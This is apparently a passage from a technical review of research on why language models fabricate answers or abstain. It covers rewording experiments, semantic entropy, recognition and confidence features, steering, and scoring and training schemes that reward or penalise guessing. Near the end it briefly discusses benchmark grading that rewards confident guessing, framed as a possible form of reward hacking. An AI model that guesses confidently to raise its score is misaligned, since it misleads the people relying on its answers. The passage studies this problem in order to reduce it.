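Some wrong answers look like fabrications even though the model can produce the fact. Kim and colleagues estimated how common these are in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B by rewording questions from two factual datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Of the questions first answered wrongly, 62 per cent got a correct answer under at least one condition when each question was reworded ten times. Another 36 per cent got confident wrong answers throughout, and 2 per cent got an expression of uncertainty but never the right answer.

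The 62 per cent needs careful reading, because one correct answer is enough to count. With 30 rewordings, the typical recoverable question got a correct answer on only 17 per cent of them from Gemma and 13 per cent from Llama, which is about five and four out of 30. Some of those may be lucky guesses. If a model without the fact had a 5 per cent chance of guessing right each time, and its guesses were independent, it would succeed at least once in ten attempts with probability

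1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not give hints, and found that on average they barely changed the probability of the right answer. This rules out leaked information, but a correct answer could still be a lucky guess, which is much more likely for a question with five plausible answers than for a birthday.

Attempts to correct the errors suggest a real difference between recoverable and persistent ones. On average, the tested methods that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected 29.5 per cent of the recoverable errors they detected and only 3.9 per cent of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20 per cent of the persistent errors. Still, errors on questions that are easy to guess would also be easier to correct, so luck could account for part of the gap between the two groups.

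Other tests give very different proportions. When Tong and colleagues sorted errors on TriviaQA, they attributed only 11.2 per cent to a competing association overriding a fact the model knew, 37.4 per cent to missing knowledge, and 47.6 per cent to wrong knowledge, meaning that the model had learned a false association and repeated it. They used a different test of knowledge and gave the model pairs of candidate answers, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. The share of apparent fabrications that are really retrieval failures is therefore uncertain. Learned falsehoods are also a separate source of content, and they produce one dominant wrong answer instead of many candidates.

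When Kim and colleagues included their instruction inviting "I don't know", the share of questions that received only confident wrong answers fell from 36 to 4 per cent, and the share that received an expression of uncertainty but no correct answer rose from 2 to 32 per cent. These figures don't measure how many individual replies changed, because one uncertain reply is enough to reclassify a question. But they do show that, for most of the persistent errors, changing the instructions could produce an abstention or a hedged answer.

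### Semantic entropy

If missing facts leave several candidates close together, a model's repeated answers should disagree. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a way of detecting confabulations called *semantic entropy*. The method has three steps. A program asks the model the same question several times, with random sampling. It then groups the answers that imply each other. Finally, it calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

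SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of group c, which one can estimate from its share of the answers. Three identical answers give an entropy of 0. The three birthdays in Kalai's example give ln 3, about 1.10, which is the most that three answers can give.

According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 medical article, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than measures based on individual token probabilities did. It also improved accuracy by letting a system answer selectively. The result was important in 2024, partly because the method requires neither retraining nor access to hidden states.

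Tong and colleagues later tested how well semantic entropy distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They used AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.71 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on DROP, a set of reading questions, but only 0.52 on the ScientistQA questions about facts the model had learned. On those questions, the model often repeats the same wrong name, so the entropy is low. Such consistent errors fall outside Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation.

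Their own detector, which removes cues and measures how the model's preference changes, scored 0.91 on those ScientistQA questions and 0.95 on TriviaQA. But it is a classifier trained on labelled answers, and it also uses hidden states and a competing candidate answer. Semantic entropy uses none of these, so the comparison is stronger evidence of where semantic entropy fails than of how much the new detector improves on it.

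The results of Kim and colleagues agree with this. Among uncertainty-based methods, those that compare the meanings of repeated answers were best at correcting recoverable errors, while those that read the model's internal states were best at detecting persistent ones. So disagreement between answers does not show that the fact is missing. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, treats incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief. That may be right, but the model can still have the correct answer among its candidates.

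Low entropy also does not show that an intervention has worked. In the invented 1968 example, deleting Newman lowers the entropy from 1.42 to 1.24, so a detector would probably flag both Newman and his replacement. A model that always abstained would have an entropy of 0, and so would one that always answered "Spencer Tracy". One has to read the answers to tell whether the fabrication has become an abstention or just more consistent.

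### Text that the model is already continuing

Candidate answers can also come from the model's input. Sadi and colleagues put false statements into short texts, such as that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and asked models about them. They compared Pythia models, which use attention to combine information from different tokens, with Mamba models, which use another mechanism but have similar sizes and the same training data. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the false statement in 650 of 666 cases and Mamba in 566. The gap was much wider at 1.4 billion parameters, where Pythia repeated it in 648 cases and Mamba in 186.

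The difference remained for facts that both models in a pair had answered correctly without the text, so a model can take a wrong answer from the text even when it can give the right one without it. However, the prompts included worked examples with instructions to answer only from the text, so the models repeated the statement partly because they were following instructions. Without any text, the two 2.8-billion-parameter models each answered 3 of 200 obscure questions correctly, and both gave wrong answers to 182 of them.

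A model also continues from the text of its own reply. Once a reply has named Paul Newman, for example, the next sentence may describe the film for which he supposedly won. In a second experiment, Sadi and colleagues collected 111 answers in which one of three instruction-tuned models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at that fact, replaced it with either the correct fact or a different wrong one, and let the model continue.

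Of the original answers, 92.5 per cent contained at least one further error after the first wrong fact. Replacing that fact with the correct one lowered the figure to 48.1 per cent, but replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well. Among the 97 answers that continued in both versions, later errors appeared in 45.4 per cent after the correct fact and 39.2 per cent after the new wrong one, a difference well within chance. When asked the question on its own, the models gave the right answer for only 2 of the 111 items. These results count against reading the drop as a sign that the models knew the truth and were misled by their own mistake.

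The later fabrications therefore depended on which fact came before them, but whether that fact was true had no detectable effect. Sadi and colleagues leave two explanations open. The original wrong fact may have supported a chain of further claims that any substitution breaks, or some of the later claims may have been separate fabrications that happened to appear less often after new text. The selection of the answers also contributes to the improvement. Each selected answer already contained a further claim built on the error, so even a rerun from the original wrong fact would tend to look better. The continuations were about equally long in all versions, so differences in length do not explain the improvement.

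A reply into which the researchers inserted a new wrong fact still contains that fabrication, even if it has no later errors. The models declined to continue in 5 cases after the correct fact and in 12 after the new wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other 99 cases with the wrong fact, they continued from it.

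## How a model comes to answer or abstain

A model that lacks a fact usually has several plausible candidates for the answer, but it can abstain instead of giving one. Researchers have two main explanations of what determines which it does. On the recognition account, a model answers if the name in the question is one it has learned facts about. On the confidence account, it answers if it is confident enough in its best candidate. The two accounts predict the same behaviour for most questions, but they differ when someone asks for an obscure fact about a famous person, because the model recognises the name but isn't confident in any candidate.

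### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the model complete statements about each. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that this sorting is rough, because a model can guess an attribute of something it has no facts about.

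They then took the hidden state at the last token of each name and used sparse autoencoders to split it into features at every layer. Each feature got a separation score for known names,

s = f(known) − f(unknown),

where f is the share of names on which the feature is active. A score near 1 means that the feature is active on almost every known name and almost no unknown one. Swapping the two terms gives the score for unknown names. To find features that work for players, films, cities and songs alike, they ranked each feature by its worst score across the four types.

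In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The best "known" feature is active on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and the best "unknown" feature on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown features were active more often and the known features less often, so the features probably respond to more than odd spellings.

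These features came from the base model, the network before its developers train it to hold conversations. Ferrando and colleagues then used 100 questions about unknown entities to test whether the same directions affect abstention in the chat version. The unaltered Gemma 2 2B abstained on some of them. Steering with the unknown direction raised abstention to almost 100 per cent, and steering with the known direction lowered it slightly. In a third test, they changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown direction, and abstentions fell sharply.

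When asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, the unaltered model abstained. With the known direction added, the model invented a fact about him. Pushing in the opposite direction made the model abstain on a question about a well-known player. But adding the known direction had only a small effect on the abstention rate, so the Wilson Brown example is not typical.

The push towards abstention worked much better, but two details of the method may exaggerate its effect. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, and a vector that long can change replies whatever its direction. The researchers also identified abstentions by searching for set phrases, which can inflate the count. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and a later section describes an attempt to replicate them in a 27-billion-parameter model.

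Recognising a name also affects how well the model recalls facts about it. The attention heads that move a person's or film's attributes to the end of the question attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" direction reduced this attention, even for known names, while steering with the "known" direction increased it. Steering towards "unknown" may therefore encourage abstention but also make the fact harder to recall. If the model then answered anyway, it would be more likely to fabricate.

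### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic traced how recognition leads to an answer or an abstention in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given question, they graphed which features raise or lower the activity of others and so affect the next token.

Michael Batkin is a name the model has no facts about. The model continued the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. When asked in the chat format which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

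The chat format leads the model to abstain because it activates a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer". Features that respond to any exchange between a human and an assistant activate this group, so the model abstains by default. Features for unfamiliar names make the group more active. The word "sport" activates other features that push the model to name a sport, but in Batkin's case they are too weak to override the "can't answer" features.

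When asked about Michael Jordan's sport, the model replied "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, so the model answers instead of abstaining.

A familiar name can also switch off abstention when the model lacks the requested fact. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It abstained when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. The model then apparently chose a plausible title from his field.

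The researchers tested this explanation by changing the activity of the features:

| Question | Unaltered reply | Change | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Abstention | Boost "known answer" | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Inhibit "known answer" | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Boost "unknown name" | No abstention |
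| A paper by Batson | Abstention | Boost "known answer" | A fabrication |
| A paper by Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Strongly inhibit "known answer" | Abstention |

In the Karpathy example, the intervention turned a fabricated answer into an abstention, and the model had produced that fabrication without any interference. But this is a single example, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Boosting "unknown name" also failed to make the model abstain about Jordan, which suggests the same thing.

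Inhibiting the features that hold back abstention made the model abstain, but suppressing a candidate in the same model promoted the next candidate. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked which further symptom to check for. The model's two most likely replies were both signs of pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. When the researchers inhibited the features for pre-eclampsia, the most likely reply became decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile-duct disorders that the model's features had represented as the alternative diagnosis. The original replies were reasonable rather than fabricated, but one would expect suppressing a fabricated answer to have the same effect.

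A model may say "I don't know" because of the role it is playing as well as because a name is unfamiliar, so the reply does not prove that it lacks the fact. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a researcher instructed Claude 3.5 Haiku to be a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it did not know and suggested playing with blocks. Without the instruction, it correctly answered 3√3. Features for speaking as a child contributed to the "I don't know" reply, as did a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved". This last feature was inactive when the model, still in the preschool role, answered a question about the square root of 25. Boosting the feature there made the model more likely to abstain.

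### Confidence in an answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the confidence account in four phases. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion.

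In phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers divided all the logits by a constant and took the resulting probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. They set the constant on separate questions so that, for example, answers with a confidence of 70 per cent would be right about 70 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1, which means its raw probabilities were far too extreme.

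In phase 2, they added a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models to choose it if no option was clearly correct. GPT-4o's results, converted here from percentages, were:

| GPT-4o, 1,000 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 637 | 363 | – |
| With the option to abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 |

Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicts abstention in phase 2 from confidence in phase 1. For GPT-4o, it is approximately

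P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − 77) / 20)),

where C is confidence in per cent. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77 per cent, which the researchers call its implicit threshold. The threshold is soft. At a confidence of 57 per cent the curve gives a 73 per cent chance of abstaining, and at 97 per cent the chance is still 27 per cent. The instructions encouraged caution, so the figure describes GPT-4o under those instructions and may not hold elsewhere.

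Confidence predicted abstention better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text, with an effect about ten times as large as that of any of these. Still, confidence alone was a weak predictor, scoring 0.106 on a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect.

The abstentions were also poorly targeted at wrong answers, which fell by 229 while correct answers fell by 337. If GPT-4o had withheld 566 of its original answers at random, about 158 wrong ones would have remained, which is about nine-tenths of the reduction it achieved. These totals do not show what happened on each question, but the new instructions evidently affected which option GPT-4o favoured as well as whether it abstained, since in 18 per cent of cases the option it had chosen in phase 1 was no longer the most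 probable of the four.

Phase 3 tested whether changing a model's confidence changes whether it abstains. The researchers used Gemma 3 27B, because steering requires access to a model's hidden states. They chose 50 questions that it had answered correctly, 25 with a wide margin between its best option and abstention and 25 with a narrow margin. They averaged each group's hidden states at the last token before the answer, then subtracted the narrow-margin average from the wide-margin average to get a direction towards high confidence. The opposite direction points towards low confidence.

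Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. The steering vector was at most 6 per cent as long as the hidden state it was added to, much shorter than the one Ferrando and colleagues used. Its length alone cannot explain the result, because vectors of equal length had opposite effects.

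The experiment shows that a small push along the direction can control abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence. The researchers defined the two groups by the probability of the best option minus the probability of abstaining. The groups therefore differed in their tendency to abstain as well as in their confidence, with average abstention probabilities of 12 and 27 per cent. A direction derived from them could change abstention directly rather than through confidence. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the effect passed through a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift also includes the probability of abstaining.

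The accuracy figures show what replaced the abstentions. Accuracy among the questions Gemma answered was 59.2 per cent under the strongest low-confidence push and 53.7 per cent under the strongest high-confidence push. As shares of all the questions, this gives:

| Gemma 3 27B | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence push | 19.8 | 13.7 | 66.5 |
| High-confidence push | 49.9 | 43.1 | 7.0 |

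Moving from the first push to the second added about 30 percentage points of correct answers and 29 of wrong ones. About half of the added answers were therefore correct, whereas guessing among four options would be right only a quarter of the time, so the model could have correctly answered many of the questions it abstained on. Pushing in the other direction removed correct answers at about the same rate as wrong ones.

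In phase 4, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold between 0 and 100 per cent. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence in phase 1 still helped to predict which questions they would abstain on. GPT-4o was more cautious than its instructions required. When it was 80 per cent confident and the threshold was only about 46 per cent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Gemma 3 27B largely ignored the original instruction and abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers tried 20 rewordings, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80 per cent at the highest threshold. Whether a model abstains at a given level of confidence therefore depends heavily on how the user phrases the request.

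### Whether recognition and confidence are one signal

Recognition and confidence could be two descriptions of the same thing, since a model usually has a strongly favoured answer for a familiar name but not for an unfamiliar one. Steering Gemma 2 with the recognition features also slightly changed its answer when it was asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, as expected if recognition contributes to confidence.

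However, researchers found the two signals in different places. The recognition features in Gemma 2 2B appear at the name, by about layer 9. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence at the last token before the answer, best at layer 37, but hardly at all at the end of the question, before the model had processed the options. The multiple-choice format may largely explain that last result, because a model cannot favour one of four options before it reaches them. With an open question, it might favour a candidate much earlier.

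Confidence may also be more than one signal. In a separate run, the researchers asked each model to rate its phase 1 answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings correlated only weakly (about 0.3 to 0.4) with the confidence derived from the probabilities, and were worse than that measure at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models, each measure helped predict abstention even after controlling for the other.

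Ferrando and colleagues found another candidate feature in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B. They looked only at questions the model had answered, and searched for features whose activity just before the reply differed between right and wrong answers. The best one distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on statements that something is undisclosed or under investigation. So the model sometimes had an internal sign of uncertainty and fabricated an answer anyway. This is hard to reconcile with a single signal that always leads to abstention when the fact is missing, although the sign may have been too weak to cross a threshold.

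Recognition and confidence are most plausibly separate but connected. Recognition changes how much attention the model pays to a name, and so how strongly a fact about it reaches the point where the answer begins. This would then affect confidence in the candidate answers. The Karpathy example cannot settle the question because nobody reported how confident the model was in the title. Both accounts predict the fabrication if the model strongly favoured the famous paper, but if several titles were about equally likely, recognition must have overridden low confidence. Boosting recognition on such questions while measuring the candidates' probabilities would distinguish the two accounts.

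### Which behaviour is the default

In its chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default, and recognition switches that default off. Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B instead answers unless something triggers an abstention.

Kazei's evidence comes from ConfabQA, his set of 784 questions. Qwen abstained on 147 of the 488 questions about events after its training data but on none of the 296 about earlier events, even though it got 156 of those wrong. For example, it named Theodore Roosevelt as the 27th US president instead of William Howard Taft, and Konrad Adenauer as the West German chancellor from 1969 to 1974 instead of Willy Brandt. Nearly every question about a later event names a year, and he concludes that this cue, rather than general uncertainty, triggers the abstentions.

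Some of the 147 replies counted as abstentions are not admissions of ignorance. One falsely stated that there was no Secretary of the Treasury as of January 2025. Google's Gemini, used as a second grader with web search, reclassified 38 of the 147 as wrong answers and counted 12 other replies as abstentions, for a total of 121. The count is therefore less certain, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because fewer true abstentions would make answering look even more like the default.

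ConfabQA alone cannot show whether a model abstains because it lacks a fact or because the question involves a recent date. PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of widely varying fame, is a better test because its questions do not depend on recent events. Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 1.7 per cent of PopQA questions, and Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 62.9 per cent. Llama had also abstained on nearly all its failures on the later ConfabQA questions. The two models clearly differ in how readily they abstain, whether or not the question contains a date.

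A simple formula helps to show what "default" means here. Let d be the model's score for abstaining minus its score for answering, so that it abstains when d is above zero:

d = b + u − k.

Suppose a model abstains when d = b + u − k is above zero. The chat format alone contributes b, signs that the fact is missing, such as an unfamiliar name or a recent year, contribute u, and recognition or a strong candidate answer contributes k. If b is above zero, the model abstains by default. To take invented numbers, let b be 1 in one model and −1 in another. Asked about an unfamiliar name with u = 0.5 and k = 0, the first model abstains (d = 1.5) and the second fabricates (d = −0.5). If the question also mentions a recent year that raises u to 2, the second model abstains too (d = 1). A famous name with k = 1.5 and u = 0 makes the first model answer (d = −0.5), even if it lacks the fact.

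Kazei cites the recognition experiments as evidence that Gemma 2, like Claude, abstains by default, but they do not clearly support this. If b were well above zero, removing the "unknown" direction would eliminate u, but the model would still abstain on unfamiliar names. Instead, abstentions fell sharply, as we would expect if the model answers by default and abstains when a name looks unfamiliar. Abstentions could also have fallen because the direction carries part of b, so that removing it lowered both b and u. But in Kazei's runs on PopQA and TriviaQA, Gemma 2 2B abstained at most five times, which is hard to reconcile with a strong default towards abstention.

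Whether a model answers or abstains by default does not seem to be a fixed property of its family. Llama 3.2 3B abstains readily, but Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions in phase 2. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on at least 27 per cent, although every question had a correct option and none depended on the post-2024 events that triggered Qwen3-1.7B's abstentions. The pattern of Llama abstaining and Qwen answering therefore does not hold across the two experiments, though the models differ in size and generation, and a multiple-choice test with an explicit option to abstain is very different from an open question.

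A single model can have different defaults. Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed pickleball when continuing plain text but abstained in the chat format. The first Gemma 2B chat model declined almost every question about basketball players but answered enough questions about films, cities and songs for Ferrando and colleagues to study its errors. In the formula, b therefore depends on the format and perhaps the topic.

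The default more likely comes from training after the base stage. The recognition features that Ferrando and colleagues found in the base Gemma 2 also affected abstention in the chat version, so chat training probably connected abstention to a distinction the model had already learned. Kazei likewise attributes Llama's behaviour to a stage of training aimed at factual accuracy, which the next section describes. Kazei reports no equivalent for Qwen3 or Gemma, but Ferrando and colleagues quote Gemma 2's developers as saying they included data encouraging the model to decline, in order to reduce hallucinations. Knowing that a model was trained on such data is therefore not enough to predict how often it will abstain. The amount, topics and wording of the examples may all matter.

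None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training, because each family also has its own base model. Kazei proposes changing the training recipe while keeping the family the same. If two chat models trained from the same Qwen base abstained at very different rates on PopQA, family could not explain the difference.

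## How training sets the balance between guessing and abstaining

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces the base model. In *post-training*, developers teach the base model to hold a conversation by showing it example replies and rewarding the better replies it writes. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces fabrications even if the text contains no errors, and that post-training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

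### Why pretraining leaves errors on rare facts

The argument about pretraining starts with judging whether a given reply is valid, which is easier than answering. Any language model can be used for this task by accepting replies to which it assigns a probability above some threshold and rejecting the rest. If this method misjudges many replies, the model must also generate many errors.

To make this exact, let V be the set of valid replies and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, and set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong replies. Test the judge on a mixture, half of it valid training text and half wrong replies picked at random. If it misjudges a share J of the mixture, the probability that the model generates an error satisfies

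err ≥ 2J − |V|/|E| − δ.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a wrong reply, that reply has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes generate it. Rejecting valid replies also implies errors by the model, but this link depends on δ, the gap between the probability the model gives to accepted replies and their share of the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. So if the judge rejects a tenth of the training text, the model puts about a tenth of its probability on rejected replies. The valid replies among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of that tenth falls on errors.

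For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, and no judge can pick out the right date for someone whose birthday is not in the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are from the *singleton rate*, sr, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. They use an idea from Alan Turing that if many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. If 20 per cent of birthday statements are the only mention of that person's birthday, the base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

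The "about" can hide a large gap. With N training statements and at least m wrong answers to every question, the guarantee, which holds with 99 per cent probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For sr = 0.2, m = 364 and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 8 per cent with a million statements and 18 per cent with a hundred million.

Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text does not remove this floor, because the theorem already allows for them. The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so it applies to birthdays but not to spelling, which models rarely get wrong. *Innovation* (2026) points out a limit of the 2024 framework that the theorem grew out of. That framework defines a fact as anything the source of the training text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a true statement that is absent from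 Wikipedia. The 2025 version instead takes as given which replies are valid and which are wrong.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Ordinary tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering can only raise its score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks (standard test sets) that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining.

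A developer who chooses between model versions by accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer one that turns a fabricated answer into an abstention over one that replaces it with a new guess, which at least has some chance of being right.

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold t, and give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

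p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, that is, when p > t. Answering therefore pays only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) If a model's confidence is 0.5, its expected score from answering is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, its expected score is +0.5, so it should guess.

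Even a very small penalty can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, two OpenAI models scored as follows, according to Kalai and colleagues:

| SimpleQA | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's. If each wrong answer loses L points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L, so gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher once L exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04.

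In the *Nature* version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points each still scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

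They also tested a simple correction, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the correction reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, it raised every model's score at every penalty, though at a penalty of zero the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Like semantic entropy, this check misses a fabrication that the model repeats.

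### Objections

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination is a structural property of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and that incentives can only limit its outward expression. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can abstain. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know" would never fabricate. This refutes the claim that fabrication is inevitable, but such a program is far from a general-purpose model, so it provides little evidence of how rarely a useful model could fabricate. Still, limiting the outward expression of missing knowledge is very useful to the person asking, because they get an abstention instead of a fabricated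 answer.

The incentive to guess also varies greatly with the type of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that guessing always beats abstaining on multiple-choice questions, where even a random choice can score, but that on open questions it helps only if the model has some information. A blind choice among four options scores 0.25 points on average, while a blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365, or less than 0.003. Grading alone can hardly explain fabricated birthdays, unless models learn to guess on questions where guessing raises their score and then do the same on questions where it gains them almost nothing.

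Human preferences, like benchmarks, can encourage models to guess. Many developers train models on people's preferences between replies, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Better benchmark scoring would not change this preference, and it would affect a model only indirectly unless developers train on the benchmark. Kalai and colleagues respond that developers use scores to guide their decisions throughout development, including the choice of data and algorithms.

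The evidence for the two causes of confabulation, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, is uneven. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. An experiment could isolate the reward's effect by training the same model on the same questions and changing only how abstentions are scored.

### Teaching abstention by example

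The most direct way to train a model to abstain is to find questions it gets wrong and teach it to reply that it does not know. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes doing this in the factuality stage of post-training. Meta took passages from the pretraining text and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one, answer it several times, and grade the answers against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta had Llama 3 write a refusal and trained the model to give that reply.

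The stage therefore selects questions on which the model confidently fabricates answers and pairs each one with an abstention, so that training turns fabrications into abstentions. The paper does not report how many fabrications became abstentions afterwards, or how many became different fabrications.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, sort questions in a similar way but train the model's hidden states instead of its words. The model answers each question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. Subtracting the known group's average hidden state at one layer from the unknown group's gives a direction v that points towards "unknown". For a question with hidden state h, the target is the steered state h + αv if the question is unknown and h − αv if it is known. They then retrain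 a small part of that layer to bring its hidden states close to these targets. In effect, this builds the steering into the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so the model needs no intervention while it runs. The direction comes from what the model knows, not from examples of abstention, so the method works only if the model already has some tendency to abstain when its hidden state looks "unknown".

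The main results, on test questions from sources or groups not used in training, were:

| CASAL | PopQA before (%) | PopQA after (%) | TriviaQA before (%) | TriviaQA after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attempts on unknown questions | 74.4 | 23.4 | 50.7 | 32.4 |
| Abstentions on known questions | 18.2 | 19.1 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| Accuracy on known questions | 91.1 | 84.3 | 95.8 | 90.1 |

Over-abstention rose by about 1 percentage point on PopQA and 4 on TriviaQA, and the training also seems to have turned some correct answers into wrong ones. For each set, accuracy and abstentions on known questions add up to more than 100 per cent, so accuracy presumably counts only the questions that the model attempted. If so, wrong answers rose from about 7 to 13 per cent of known questions on PopQA and from about 4 to 9 per cent on TriviaQA. Another table in the paper shows almost no loss on TriviaQA,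 so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues also report that training on TriviaQA reduced wrong attempts on a different dataset, EntityQA, from 50.7 to 11.7 per cent. But the EntityQA figures for wrong attempts and accuracy from before training are identical to those for TriviaQA. This looks like a copying error, so the true size of the drop is unclear.

The model seldom gets an unknown question right, so most of the 51-point fall on PopQA must come from new abstentions. But these figures are all totals, so they do not show whether the remaining fabrications are the original ones or replacements.

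### Rewarding abstention above error

In reinforcement learning, the model generates several replies to a question, and a grader scores each one. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a version in which the push on reply i is proportional to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where rᵢ is the reply's reward and sd is the standard deviation within the group.

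They compared a binary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, with a ternary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The ternary reward is the scoring rule above with t = 0.5. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one fabrication. Under the binary reward, both score −1, so neither is above the average and the model learns nothing from them. Under the ternary reward, the abstention scores above the average of −0.5 and becomes more likely.

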